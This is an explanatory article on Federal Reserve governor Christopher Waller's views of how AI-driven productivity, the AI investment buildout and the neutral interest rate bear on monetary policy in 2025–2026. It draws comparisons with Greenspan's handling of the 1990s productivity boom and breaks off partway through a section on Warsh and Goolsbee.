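# Christopher Waller on AI-driven productivity growth and monetary policy

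## Christopher Waller and how the Fed sets interest rates

Christopher Waller is an American economist and one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. In October 2025 he told an audience of financial technologists that he hoped artificial intelligence would raise productivity enough for incomes to grow without inflation. Marketplace's *Why would the Fed consider a half-percentage-point hike in December?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called for the Fed to raise interest rates by half a percentage point at its next meeting, twice the usual step. These positions are compatible because AI may well make the economy more productive over a decade and still add to inflation while companies are building it, and a central banker has to set the interest rate for this year.

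Waller spent most of his career as an academic. He earned his bachelor's degree at Bemidji State University in Minnesota and his doctorate at Washington State University, then taught at Indiana, Kentucky and Notre Dame. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame economist appointed senior VP for Federal Reserve* lists his fields as monetary theory, dollarization (a country's use of the dollar instead of its own currency) and the political economy of central banking. In 2009 he became director of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the Fed's twelve regional banks. President Trump nominated him to the Board of Governors, and the Senate confirmed him in December 2020 by 48 votes to 47. His term runs to January 31, 2030, according to Federal Reserve History's *Christopher J. Waller*. The St. Louis Fed (2020) described his appointment as a move from advising on monetary policy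 to joining the group that sets it.

### The goals, the policy rate and the neutral rate

Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which economists call the dual mandate. The Fed defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers what households consume. Core PCE inflation leaves out food and energy because their prices swing for reasons that often have little to do with the rest of the economy. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said in October that inflation had run above the goal for close to six years (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

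The Fed pursues both goals mainly through its policy rate, the federal funds rate, which is the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) votes about every six weeks on a target range for it. Rates on mortgages, car loans and company debt tend to follow. When the policy rate rises, households and firms borrow and spend less, firms hire fewer people, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. The committee usually changes the range in steps of 25 basis points, or a quarter of a percentage point.

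Waller has one of the twelve votes. The others belong to the six other governors, the president of the New York Fed, and four of the other regional presidents, who take turns. On October 28, 2026, the committee voted 10 to 2 to keep the range at 3.75 to 4 percent, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026).

"I only have one instrument, it's very blunt," Waller said in the UNSW BusinessThink interview *Chris Waller*, adding that he worries only about aggregates. The FOMC cannot set one interest rate for AI data centers and another for houses, and a high rate affects housebuilders first.

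Whether a given policy rate is high or low depends on the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy when inflation is at target. Economists write its real, inflation-adjusted value as r*. Nobody can observe it, so they estimate it. Suppose r* is 1 percent. With inflation at 2 percent, a neutral policy rate would be 3 percent, and a policy rate just under 4 percent would be restrictive, meaning that it holds back spending and hiring. Now suppose that a technology boom has lifted r* to 2 percent. Neutral is then 4 percent, and the same policy rate restrains nothing. (The numbers are only an illustration; Waller has his own definition and estimate.)

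### More supply later, more demand now

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. When it grows faster, the economy can supply more from the same hours, and employers can raise pay without raising prices. If a firm raises hourly pay by 3 percent and gets 3 percent more output per hour, its unit labor cost, or labor cost per unit of output, stays the same. Central bankers therefore welcome faster productivity growth when inflation is too high.

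But the spending starts before the extra output arrives. Companies that expect to sell AI services must first build data centers and buy chips, power and software, an effort known as the AI buildout. Capital spending by the five largest investors in data centers was $200 billion in 2024 and should approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). For comparison, all private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion. Shareholders also add to demand if stock prices rise because investors expect future profits. They feel richer and spend some of the gain now, years before the technology has produced the goods to meet that spending.

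In October 2026 Waller said that productivity gains from AI usually take years to appear and were not yet fully visible in the data, while trillions of dollars of investment were pushing up demand in the short term, as the Chinese outlet 界面 reported in *美联储理事沃勒：AI生产率红利尚需数年显现，巨额投资短期推高需求* (2026). He added that the big cloud companies' demand is not very sensitive to price. If so, a higher interest rate may do little to slow their spending, and more of the slowdown would have to come from everyone else.

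Neither effect is easy to measure as it happens. On the demand side, the Minneapolis Fed economist Alisdair McKay pointed out in August 2026 that total private investment had stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, because housing investment shrank as spending on computing equipment soared. Two months later, Warsh described capital expenditures as a historically high share of GDP. Both can be right, since Warsh was probably leaving out housing, but a flat investment share suggests less pressure on prices than a historically high one.

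The effect on supply is less clear. In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Fed staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that US productivity growth had risen in recent years, but that the rise mostly predated generative AI. They judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far. They also found that higher software prices and a surge in the cost of memory chips and other data center inputs had together been large enough to raise headline inflation. On this evidence, the AI boom had begun to add to inflation before producing the productivity gains that could reduce it.

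Even the raw figures are often revised after the FOMC has voted. Warsh mentioned that statisticians had revised growth in the first half of 2026 from 1.8 percent to 2.4 percent. Productivity is output divided by hours, so if hours are unchanged, that revision adds about 0.6 points to productivity growth, easily enough to turn an ordinary year into a promising one. In *AI and the global economy*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues make the general point that AI blurs the signals central banks use to judge the state of the economy, because it affects demand and supply at once.

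A rate-setter who counts on a productivity boom that fails to come will have kept rates too low and let inflation persist, while ignoring a real boom would keep people out of work unnecessarily. Warsh has argued that AI's benefits to supply justify low rates, but Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, called it risky to rely on future productivity growth to solve today's inflation, as Axios reported in *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

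### The speech of October 15, 2025

Waller's fullest account of what AI will do to the economy is *Innovation at the speed of AI* (2025), a speech he gave at DC Fintech Week in Arlington, Virginia. He places himself between the "doomers", who expect lost jobs and concentrated power, and the techno-optimists, who expect an unprecedented leap in growth, though by the end he is much closer to the optimists. He organizes the speech around his view that every major technology disrupts work and social life, shifts power, and raises living standards.

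Most of Waller's evidence on disruption is about how fast new technologies spread. Half of American homes had electricity by 1920 and 85 percent by 1945. Personal computers took about 20 years to become widespread, the internet 12 and smartphones 6, and AI is spreading faster still. He tends to think the transition for workers will be quicker too, but says nobody really knows.

The job losses also come before the benefits. When the car appeared, it was obvious that saddlemakers would lose their jobs, but few people foresaw that they could use their skills to make car seats. Waller thought the same thing was happening with AI. He cited a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that found that employment fell by about 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. (The figure is only for workers aged 22 to 25, which Waller didn't mention.)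 Retailers had told him that they were cutting call-center and IT jobs, mostly by not replacing people who left. A New York Fed survey found very few firms laying people off because of AI, though firms expected more such layoffs.

Waller expects AI to take power from experts, just as the printing press took control of the written word from the Catholic Church and personal computers took control of computing from the people who ran mainframes. For example, a nurse with a diagnostic tool can do work that once needed more training. He thinks those who earned "economic rents", payments beyond what it would take to get them to do the work, will lose them, and the rest of us will be better off.

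Waller warns that GDP will miss part of AI's contribution to living standards. An AI agent that plans a holiday or pays the bills frees up leisure time for its user, but that time adds to measured output only if the user spends it on paid work. This is a minor point in the speech, but it matters for any attempt to infer AI's effects from official productivity figures.

Europe has often regulated new technologies before they fully develop, while the United States has experimented with them, and Waller credits the American approach with faster productivity growth. He therefore advises policymakers to manage the risks he lists, including fraud, bias and cyberattacks, and to help workers adjust. Beyond that, he says, "we must let the disruption occur". He trusts that the gains will eventually outweigh the early losses.

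### Are capital and labor complements?

That trust rests on the claim that capital and labor are complements, meaning that more machines lead firms to want more workers. If they were substitutes, more machines would lead firms to want fewer. According to Waller, Marx mistakenly treated them as substitutes and so expected mass unemployment and revolution. As evidence against this view, Waller notes that the US capital stock, in constant prices, is seven times larger than in 1950, yet the unemployment rate was 4.4 percent in September 1950 and 4.3 percent in August 2025.

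These figures refute the crude prediction that unemployment must rise as a country adds machines, but they are weaker evidence that capital and labor are complements. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is looking for work and has none. It leaves out people who have given up looking, and it does not measure pay. If machines made workers less valuable, wages could fall until firms hired them anyway, and the unemployment rate might not change. The long rise in real wages since 1950 would have been better evidence for Waller's argument.

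Comparing two months also leaves out what happened between them. Unemployment rose above 10 percent in 1982 and 2020 and fell again both times, for reasons that had little to do with the capital stock. The economy was near full employment in both September 1950 and August 2025, and the Fed tries to keep it there regardless of the capital stock.

The argument has another gap. Even if capital as a whole has complemented labor for 75 years, it does not follow that every later kind of capital will. Looms and spreadsheets took over some tasks and left people with others, which often became more valuable. A technology that could do most of those remaining tasks as well, and more cheaply, would be different. Most economists are not studying that case, but the Minneapolis Fed mentions that a few have begun to model a "post-employment economy". No technology from 1950 to 2025 was of that kind, so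 we cannot tell from that period whether AI will be.

Answering questions after the speech, Waller conceded that AI's speed would cause job losses to come before the replacement jobs, and said this was what would be "fundamentally" different, according to American Banker's *Waller*. He still assumed that the new jobs would come. But the Fed has an employment goal, and if the gap between the losses and the new jobs lasts several years, the FOMC will have to set rates throughout that period.

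So far, job losses from AI are hard to find in the aggregate data. Carollo and colleagues describe the labor-market effects as small and somewhat mixed, with some sign of harm to workers early in their careers, and Warsh reported in October 2026 that the unemployment rate was lower than a year before. This is consistent with Waller's view, but also with most of the transition being still to come, which Carollo and colleagues think likely.

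### How little the speech has to do with interest rates

Waller votes on interest rates, but he never mentions them in his speech *Innovation at the speed of AI*. His call to let the disruption occur follows a comparison of American and European regulation, so it would be a stretch to read it as advice about the policy rate. He touches on monetary policy only when he says that sustained productivity growth above 2 percent would tend to support rising real incomes without inflation pressure, and that he hopes, "as a monetary policymaker", that AI delivers it.

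Waller's next speech on AI, *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve* (Waller, 2026), was about the Fed's own use of the technology. According to headlines on the news aggregator Metals Mine, he did not comment on monetary policy or the economic outlook.

Anyone who wants Waller's view of AI and interest rates therefore has to assemble it from his speeches on the economic outlook and his answers to questions. The speeches cover AI alongside everything else that affects a rate decision. *Monetary policy at a crossroads* (Waller, 2026), for example, begins with household and business spending, tariffs, energy prices after the conflict in the Middle East, and the labor market. His answers to questions are more direct but can be very short. In an important one from February 2026, he said that if productivity is rising, the neutral rate is likely rising too, but the remark survives only as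 a single line in a headline feed carried by Metals Mine (2026).

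## Judging whether AI will lower inflation

Waller has come closest to a theory of AI and inflation in his October 2025 remark about sustained productivity growth above 2 percent. He did not explain where the 2 percent came from or how such growth would keep inflation down. His later speeches suggest that he has unit labor costs in mind.

### From productivity to prices

Unit labor costs grow at roughly the rate of wage growth minus the rate of productivity growth. In July 2026 Waller said average hourly earnings were growing at around 3.5 percent, a pace he called consistent with 2 percent inflation given solid trend productivity growth. He gave no figure for the trend, but subtracting 2 from 3.5 implies about 1.5 percent. The table shows how faster productivity growth would affect unit labor costs if wages kept growing at 3.5 percent, and how fast wages could grow if unit labor costs rose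 by 2 percent a year.

| Productivity growth | Unit labor cost growth, with wages growing 3.5 percent | Wage growth that keeps unit labor costs rising 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 2.0 percent | 3.5 percent |
| 2.1 percent | 1.4 percent | 4.1 percent |
| 3.0 percent | 0.5 percent | 5.0 percent |

If firms always charged the same markup over unit labor costs, prices would follow the middle column, and a rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 3 percent would lower inflation from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The FOMC does not want inflation that low, so it would have room to cut rates and let spending and wages grow faster. Workers could then get raises of 5 percent a year with inflation still at 2 percent, which is the outcome Waller hopes for.

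Real wages can also rise without inflation when productivity grows by 1 percent, only more slowly, so 2 percent is not a special threshold. Waller may have meant growth faster than the American average since the Second World War, which is close to 2 percent. The threshold would be an incomplete guide to setting interest rates because it leaves out wage growth. Wage growth of 6 percent is inflationary even if productivity grows by 2.5 percent, but wages can grow by 2.5 percent without causing an inflation problem when productivity grows by only 1 percent.

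Faster productivity growth also helps lower inflation only while wages lag behind. Workers who see profits rising ask for higher wages, and firms that compete for them pay those wages. Once wage growth has risen as much as productivity growth, unit labor costs climb as fast as they did before the boom. People are better off, but the boom doesn't lower inflation any further unless productivity growth picks up again.

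All of this assumes that profit margins and other costs don't change. Suppose, for illustration, that labor makes up 60 percent of the price of a typical product, and that energy, materials, tariffs and profit make up the other 40 percent. If unit labor costs rise by 1.4 percent, they add 0.84 percentage points to inflation. If everything else rises by 5.4 percent, it adds 2.16 points, bringing inflation to 3 percent. If everything else rises faster than that, inflation exceeds 3 percent even though unit labor costs are rising by only 1.4 percent.

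In 2026, wage growth of 3.5 percent and productivity growth of 2.1 percent would suggest inflation of 1.4 percent, but PCE inflation was 3.6 percent in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Waller Urges Further Rate Hikes With PCE Inflation at 3.6%* (2026). Producers' selling prices rose 5.4 percent over the year to August, and 4.7 percent without food, energy and trade services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes* (2026). Producers pay wages too, so these figures do not isolate their other costs, but the increases are far above what labor costs alone would explain.

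Profit margins also change. Huettner and Isler (2026), in *SORCE Insights*, compared how much firms in a Cleveland Fed survey had raised their prices over twelve months with how much their costs had risen. Among firms that answered both times, price increases averaged 65 percent of cost increases in January 2026 and 90 percent in August. A firm whose costs had risen 4 percent would have raised its prices by 2.6 percent at the January ratio and 3.6 percent at the August ratio, a difference of one percentage point with the same cost growth. The survey covers one region, and an average can hide large differences between firms, but one percentage point is large compared with anything in the table above. Waller had a similar worry about tariffs in July. Importers had reportedly absorbed a substantial share of the cost, and he did not know whether they would try to recover it later.

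Firms may also keep part of any saving. The Cleveland Fed (2026) reported that the firms it surveyed considered some other factors at least as important as costs when setting prices, and that they might not pass on a cost increase in full. The same could be true of a cost decrease. A company that uses AI to run its call center with half the staff can cut its prices, raise pay or keep the money, and its choice will depend a good deal on its competitors.

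There is evidence that savings eventually reach customers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026), industries with unusually strong productivity growth have seen relative declines in producer price inflation, and some of these booms coincided with new technologies. But these declines are only relative, and computers can become cheaper compared with haircuts whether average prices are rising by 2 percent or by 6. Overall inflation still depends on demand and on the Fed.

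Waller has mostly used unit labor costs to rule out wages as the cause of high inflation. In *The Economic Outlook and Some Comments on My Policy Communication* (Waller, 2026), a September speech, he said that wage growth, after allowing for productivity, was broadly consistent with inflation falling to 2 percent. He contrasted this with the inflation that followed the pandemic, when hourly earnings were growing at 5 to 6 percent a year. His reasoning is sound, but it implies that AI would have to push labor cost growth well below normal to offset the pressure on prices from energy, chips and profit margins.

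### Is the boom visible yet?

Waller has been slow to see a boom in the productivity figures. In October 2024, when productivity growth was high, he attributed it partly to a rebound. This was reasonable, since measured productivity had fallen in 2022 and fast growth after a fall may only make up the loss. A year later he went further, saying that average growth over the past few years was slower than over the past decade or several decades.

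Whether he was right depends on when "the past few years" began. He was right if they began in 2022, because productivity fell that year and lowered the average, but wrong if they began in 2023, because productivity grew by more than 2 percent a year on average in 2023 and 2024. The official figures available when he spoke showed growth of about 1.8 percent a year since the end of 2019, which was below the average of roughly 2.1 percent since 1947 but above the 1.5 percent of 2007 to 2019. His comparison with several decades was therefore fair, but the one with the past decade was doubtful. His claim also fits poorly with the later judgment of Fed staff that productivity growth had risen in recent years.

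The latest official figure is higher, at 2.1 percent growth in output per hour between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is barely above Waller's threshold and about equal to the postwar average, and one year is too short to be what he meant by "sustained".

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives annualized productivity growth of 3.6 percent for the third quarter, with unit labor costs falling 0.7 percent. For the second quarter, Newsroom America had reported productivity growth of 1.4 percent and a 1.3 percent rise in unit labor costs. Adding the two numbers for each quarter gives the approximate growth in hourly compensation, which was almost the same in both, at 2.7 percent in the second quarter and 2.9 percent in the third.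 Labor cost pressure seemed to vanish between August and November because measured productivity growth, the most volatile part of the calculation, rose sharply.

Noise like this is the main reason economists recognize a change in trend late. Suppose trend growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and the figure for a typical year misses the trend by a point in either direction. A reading of 2.5 percent in the first year could reflect the new trend or a lucky year under the old one. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so averaging four years cuts the typical error to half a point. It therefore takes four years, or about 32 FOMC meetings, for the improvement to be twice as large as the noise.

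Averaging does not as easily remove the error that strong demand introduces into productivity estimates. When demand is strong, firms get more work out of their existing staff before they hire, which raises productivity only until demand weakens. Demand was strong in the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *Fed's Waller calls for further rate increases to lower inflation* (2026) reports that Waller cited a first estimate of 3.4 percent economic growth in the third quarter, with consumer spending and AI equipment both contributing.

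The effect of AI on inflation also depends on which sectors become more productive. In September Waller responded to the complaint that AI investment is misleadingly propping up GDP because it comes from a narrow sector that uses a lot of capital and little labor. He disagreed, saying that the investment is a legitimate part of GDP and that the technology will remain important after the buildout peaks. He is right about GDP, which is supposed to count whatever the economy produces. But a sector with few workers and a lot of output can raise the national average for output per hour without making any restaurant or hospital more efficient. The restaurant's unit labor costs and the pressure on its prices then stay the same.

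Even if the trend has improved, AI may not be the cause. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, found that most firms were not using AI very intensively, if at all. They still thought AI would probably have large and persistent effects on productivity, and that growth might rise further over the next several years as firms learned to use it. If they are right, most of AI's contribution is still to come, and it would improve living standards but do little to bring down inflation in 2026. Waller remains confident about the long run, and repeated in a footnote to his September speech that AI will "reliably raise productivity and living standards".

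In November, EconoTimes reports, Waller said that when workers change employers, businesses find people whose skills suit them better, which raises productivity, real wages and profits and lets the economy grow without pushing up inflation. But workers were changing jobs less often than he would have expected, even allowing for an older and better-educated workforce. He said one possible reason was uncertainty, including uncertainty about AI. If so, AI could hold back productivity for a while by making employers reluctant to hire, before it does much to raise it, though Waller did not draw that conclusion. He said he did not yet know whether low job movement called for a monetary policy response.

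### Prices the buildout is already raising

AI's upward pressure on prices is easier to find than its downward pressure. In July 2026 Waller said three sources of inflation came up in every survey and every conversation with his business contacts: tariffs, energy prices and spillovers from demand for the AI buildout. He pointed to large price increases for semiconductors, servers, computers and peripherals. He said their effect on overall inflation had been limited so far but could grow if the investment surge continued.

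The spillover affects people who have no interest in AI. Data centers, like laptops and phones, need memory chips, storage chips and processors. When data center builders buy up the supply, consumer electronics makers have to pay more, and Waller cited reports that this was already raising retail prices.

He added that these goods used to become cheaper as they improved, and therefore subtracted from inflation. This makes the damage larger than the price increases alone suggest. Imagine a group of products that accounts for 1 percent of household spending. If its prices usually fall by 5 percent a year, it takes 0.05 points off inflation. If they rise by 15 percent instead, it adds 0.15 points. The total swing is 0.2 points, a quarter of which comes from the loss of the usual decline. (These numbers are invented, but they show how an effect can be limited and still matter to a central bank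 that is missing its target by a point and a half.)

Central bankers often look through such increases, leaving the policy rate unchanged because they expect a price to jump once and then stop rising. That reasoning works for a one-time tariff, but it is weaker for chips if demand for them keeps growing, because each year's investment can push prices up again. In July, Waller expected AI investment to remain strong in the near term and most likely through the following year.

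By September he was more relaxed. Core PCE inflation, measured over three months, had fallen from 4.76 percent in February to 3.05 percent in July, and Waller listed technology prices as only one of several risks. He also said his earlier worry that energy costs would spread to other goods and services had not come true so far.

Two months later, Waller had changed his mind about both. Hoffman (2026) covered his November 10 speech in London for Kitco News and quotes him on Fed staff research on the AI buildout and energy prices. That research gave Waller little reason to expect either pressure to ease soon.

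The work on AI began with the Institute for Supply Management's (ISM) monthly surveys of purchasing managers. These managers buy their companies' materials and equipment, so they learn about suppliers' price increases before those increases reach shops. The manufacturing survey draws on more than 400 executives in 18 industries, according to Haver Analytics. Its best-known price measure is an index in which a reading above 50 means prices are rising. The index reached 84.6 in April 2026, and Haver Analytics attributed much of that year's price pressure to energy and to supply disruptions from the conflict in the Middle East. A single index cannot separate the effect of oil prices from that of chip prices, so it cannot show how much AI contributed to the increase.

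Fed staff therefore analyzed the text of the surveys and used it to build indexes of coming price pressure, including one for high-tech products. The source is probably Vrankovich's *Pricing Sentiment* (2026), an October Fed note on measuring input cost pressure from Institute for Supply Management (ISM) responses. The indexes helped predict changes in producer prices, so Waller reasoned that they should also help predict PCE inflation. He gave the example of the high-tech index, which rose in December 2025 and jumped in January 2026, before the February producer price and inflation data showed high-tech prices escalating. The October 2026 surveys suggested that more increases were possible. The headline results in ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 55.5%* (2026) fit with this, showing that prices were rising, suppliers were delivering more slowly, and customers' inventories were too low.

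This is useful evidence that the pressure had not ended by October. But the example shows a lead of only a month or two, so it can help predict the next inflation report but is little help in predicting inflation in 2028. If Vrankovich's note is the source, it came out about eight months after the February price rises, so that episode is a success in hindsight rather than a forecast. It is also uncertain how much higher producer prices would raise PCE inflation, since companies can absorb part of an increase and households buy many things besides electronics.

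According to Hoffman, the staff found signs that core inflation had become more responsive to energy shocks since the pandemic, and that the effects could last well into 2027 if oil stayed expensive. Inflationary pressures from energy and AI may therefore persist together, and it will be hard to tell from core inflation alone how much of it AI is causing.

Other Fed officials had come to similar views. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, said in November that data center construction and AI investment were contributing to inflation, according to CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, shared this view and called the timing and scale of the productivity gains uncertain. Musalem's warning against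 relying on future productivity to solve today's inflation is similar. Even Warsh, who has used AI to argue for lower rates, left open whether and when AI would bring a significant and sustained rise in productivity, in remarks the Federal Reserve published in August.

In a survey of 45 economists outside the argument, 58 percent also expected a small effect, with AI changing PCE inflation by 0.2 percentage points or less. In the earlier example, where labor makes up 60 percent of the price, lowering inflation by 0.2 points would require AI to add a third of a point to annual productivity growth while wages stayed the same. The price increase in the hypothetical group of electronics, which makes up 1 percent of household spending, would be enough to cancel that reduction.

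## Finding the neutral interest rate and reading the 1990s precedent

AI may raise the neutral interest rate even if it barely changes inflation, and several Fed officials warned in early 2026 that it probably would. Waller agreed in a single sentence that February, but this takes some reconciling with his own theory of the neutral rate, in which productivity is not the main influence.

### Why growth should raise the neutral rate

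The textbook argument begins with households. People would rather consume now than later, so they want interest in return for waiting. If they expect to be richer in future they want more of it, because otherwise they would save less or borrow against the income to come. In the simplest growth model this gives

r* = ρ + θ × g

where ρ is time preference (the interest people would want even if their incomes never grew), g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ depends on how willing people are to substitute consumption in one year for consumption in another. The less willing they are, the higher θ is. If θ is 1, one more point of growth adds one point to r*. If θ is 2, it adds two points. Economists' estimates of θ vary widely, so the equation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

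Firms add to the effect. When a technology makes new projects more profitable, more firms want to borrow at any given interest rate, so the rate has to rise until people save enough to fund those projects.

Jefferson argued in February 2026 that persistent increases in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily, according to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026). Michael Barr, another Fed governor, expected families to save less and borrow more because they anticipated higher wages, as Fortune (2026) reported. He concluded, "The AI boom is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates."

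Jefferson was right to add the qualification about time, because r* in the equation depends on how fast the country is getting richer, not how rich it is. If AI makes productivity grow a percentage point faster for five years and growth then falls back, people keep the higher incomes, but r* returns to where it was.

Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, described three scenarios in March 2026. If productivity growth falls back to the 1 to 1.5 percent of the 2010s, the neutral policy rate might be about 2.5 percent. If growth settles near 2.25 percent after an AI surge of three to five years, neutral might be 3.1 percent, and if AI raises growth permanently, it might be 3.5 percent. Between the first two scenarios, productivity growth rises by about one percentage point and neutral by 0.6, a weaker response than the equation gives when θ is 1. But Paulson took all three rates from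 past and present FOMC projections, so they are evidence of what committee members find plausible, not of how strongly productivity growth affects the neutral rate.

The last technology boom supports the link less strongly than it seems to. According to Yung, in *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*, the Laubach-Williams model, a standard tool for estimating r*, puts the rise in r* at a full percentage point, to above 3.5 percent in 2000, when economic growth topped 4 percent. But the model's designers assumed that r* moves with trend growth.

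The equation also gives too high a level for r*. If θ is 1 and growth is 1.5 percent, r* must be above 1.5 percent for any positive time preference, but the median FOMC member puts it at about 1 percent. Something other than growth must be holding safe interest rates down, and Waller has a theory about what.

### Waller's theory of safe assets

In "Some Thoughts on r*," a speech he gave in Reykjavik, Waller (2024) uses the real yield on ten-year Treasury securities as his guide to r*, the neutral rate. Buyers of these securities have to consider where the Fed's policy rate will be over the next ten years. Most forecasters expect temporary shocks to fade and the policy rate to settle at neutral, so the yield reflects the market's view of r*, along with near-term policy and a premium for the risk of holding long-term debt.

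That yield fell for most of the past 40 years, while the real return on capital stayed roughly flat, both in the United States and elsewhere. Waller ruled out slower productivity growth and slower population growth as explanations for the divergence, because either would have lowered both returns. Treasuries differ from other investments in being safe and easy to sell, so he looked for reasons why demand for such assets had outgrown supply.

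Waller found several reasons why demand for Treasuries rose. Governments' foreign exchange reserves grew from about $1 trillion in the early 1990s to $12 trillion, and the assets of sovereign wealth funds grew from $1 trillion in 2000 to $11 trillion, with much of both held in Treasuries. Investors who had been shut out of US markets gained access to them. Aging populations wanted safer savings, and after the 2008 crisis regulators pushed banks to hold more liquid assets. Treasuries also became safer to own as inflation fell and steadied. The added demand raised the price of Treasuries, which lowered their yield.

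Waller expected few of these pressures to reverse soon. He thought r* was more likely to rise because the supply of government debt grew faster than demand for it. In October 2024 he called unsustainable fiscal policy the biggest threat to r*, according to investingLive's *More comments from FOMC Gov. Waller*.

Waller discussed AI in relation to the neutral rate, r*, on October 16, 2025, the day after his speech on the technology, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Christopher Waller* (2025). He said that the Fed controls bank reserves and that their closest substitute is short-term government debt. The r* he watches is therefore the return on that debt, "not the return on capital, not the return on AI".

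Suppose that capital earns 6 percent after inflation and safe debt earns 1 percent, so the gap is 5 points. AI then raises the return on capital to 7 percent. If the gap stays the same, r* rises to 2 percent and, with inflation at 2 percent, a neutral policy rate is 4 percent. But AI profits are uncertain, and investors may want more compensation for the risk, while banks and foreign central banks go on buying Treasuries as before. If the gap widens to 5.7 points, r* rises only to 1.3 percent and neutral to 3.3 percent. A policy rate of 3.9 percent would be restrictive in the second case and slightly loose in the first. (The figures are invented.)

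### Can the safe rate stay put?

The two returns are hard to separate because AI investment competes with Treasuries for the same savings. A cloud company that pays for a data center with cash has to sell the Treasury bills in which it kept that cash. If it borrows instead, it sells bonds to pension funds and insurers that might otherwise have bought government debt. Either way, Treasury yields have to rise to keep buyers.

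Some Treasury buyers hardly respond to yields. A bank that needs Treasuries to satisfy a liquidity rule will hold them whether they yield 3 percent or 4, and so will many central banks. The more of the market such buyers make up, the further the gap between the return on capital and the safe rate can widen. But many investors compare returns, and as long as they own some Treasuries, a rise in the return on capital should raise the safe rate by at least part of that increase.

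So far the competition for funding may be milder than data center spending suggests, because housing investment has fallen, as the Minneapolis Fed pointed out. If housing recovers while the AI buildout continues, both will need funding.

Waller's own argument also points to a higher r*. In Reykjavik he showed that productivity could not explain the gap between the two returns. His argument assumed that slower productivity growth lowers both returns, which implies that faster growth raises both. Under his theory, a real AI boom would therefore raise r*, unless the gap widened enough to cancel the effect. His February 2026 remark to the same effect, carried by Metals Mine, is consistent with his Reykjavik argument, though he has not spelled out the connection.

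The proof also has a weak point, because the return on capital that statisticians measure includes monopoly profits. If companies gained market power over those 40 years, the measured return could have stayed flat while the return on a *new* factory or server fell. Slower productivity growth could then have lowered both the return on new investment and the safe rate, as the textbook theory holds. Waller acknowledged that economists could argue about the measurement, but cited work that allowed for many such factors and still found only modest changes in the return.

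Waller is open to revising his view of r*. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2025), he said that FOMC members' estimates of the neutral policy rate ranged from about 2.5 percent to close to 4 percent. At the Council on Foreign Relations that October, he said r* might be higher than most forecasters, and maybe even the FOMC, believed. He reasoned that the economy seemed to be growing fast after more than three years of policy he considered restrictive, and that one explanation, unrelated to AI, was that policy had been less restrictive than he thought.

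In October 2026, Waller said that long-term Treasury yields had risen mainly because investors expected more growth and worried about the budget, not because they expected more inflation, as 界面 reported. That pattern is consistent with a rising r* under his Reykjavik method. He also said that the higher yields were helping to restrain demand, according to ActionForex's *Fed's Waller* (2026). Both statements can be true, but only of different parts of the increase. If yields have risen by one percentage point and half of that reflects a higher neutral rate, borrowers who expect to earn more can afford that half, and only the other half slows spending. Waller did not say how he would divide the increase.

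### What Greenspan did

Because r* can't be observed, both sides of the argument have turned to the 1990s, when Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed during the spread of computers and the internet. By mid-1996 unemployment was falling below 5.5 percent. Fed staff estimated that inflation would start to rise once unemployment fell below a level between 5.5 and 6 percent, and a substantial minority of the FOMC wanted to raise rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) recounts that Greenspan persuaded the committee to hold at 5.25 percent. He believed that information technology was raising productivity, and that workers who feared losing their jobs to automation would not press for large raises.

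Official figures at first contradicted Greenspan's view, showing productivity growth slowing from 3.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. He relied instead on anecdotes about equipment orders and bits of data from individual firms, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Greenspan legacy*. Statisticians later revised the two figures to 1.6 and 2.5 percent, which showed that productivity growth had been speeding up. By December 1997 unemployment was down to 4.7 percent and core inflation had drifted lower.

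Greenspan did not cut rates, however. Because the policy rate held steady while inflation fell, the real rate rose to around 3 percent in 1997, about as high as at the peak of the Fed's tightening in 1994 and 1995. The FOMC raised the policy rate by 25 basis points in March 1997, citing strong demand. It cut rates in 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund collapsed.

Starting in mid-1999, the committee raised the rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in less than a year. Productivity was still growing fast, but Greenspan and his colleagues had begun to worry that people who had made money on technology stocks were spending it faster than the economy could supply goods.

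### Warsh's lesson and Goolsbee's replies

Before he became chair, Warsh drew on the first half of this story. According to *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026), he wrote in December 2025 that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", and in an interview that month he praised Greenspan for trusting anecdotes and "rather esoteric data". He wanted policymakers to take a similar leap of faith on AI and favor lower rates.

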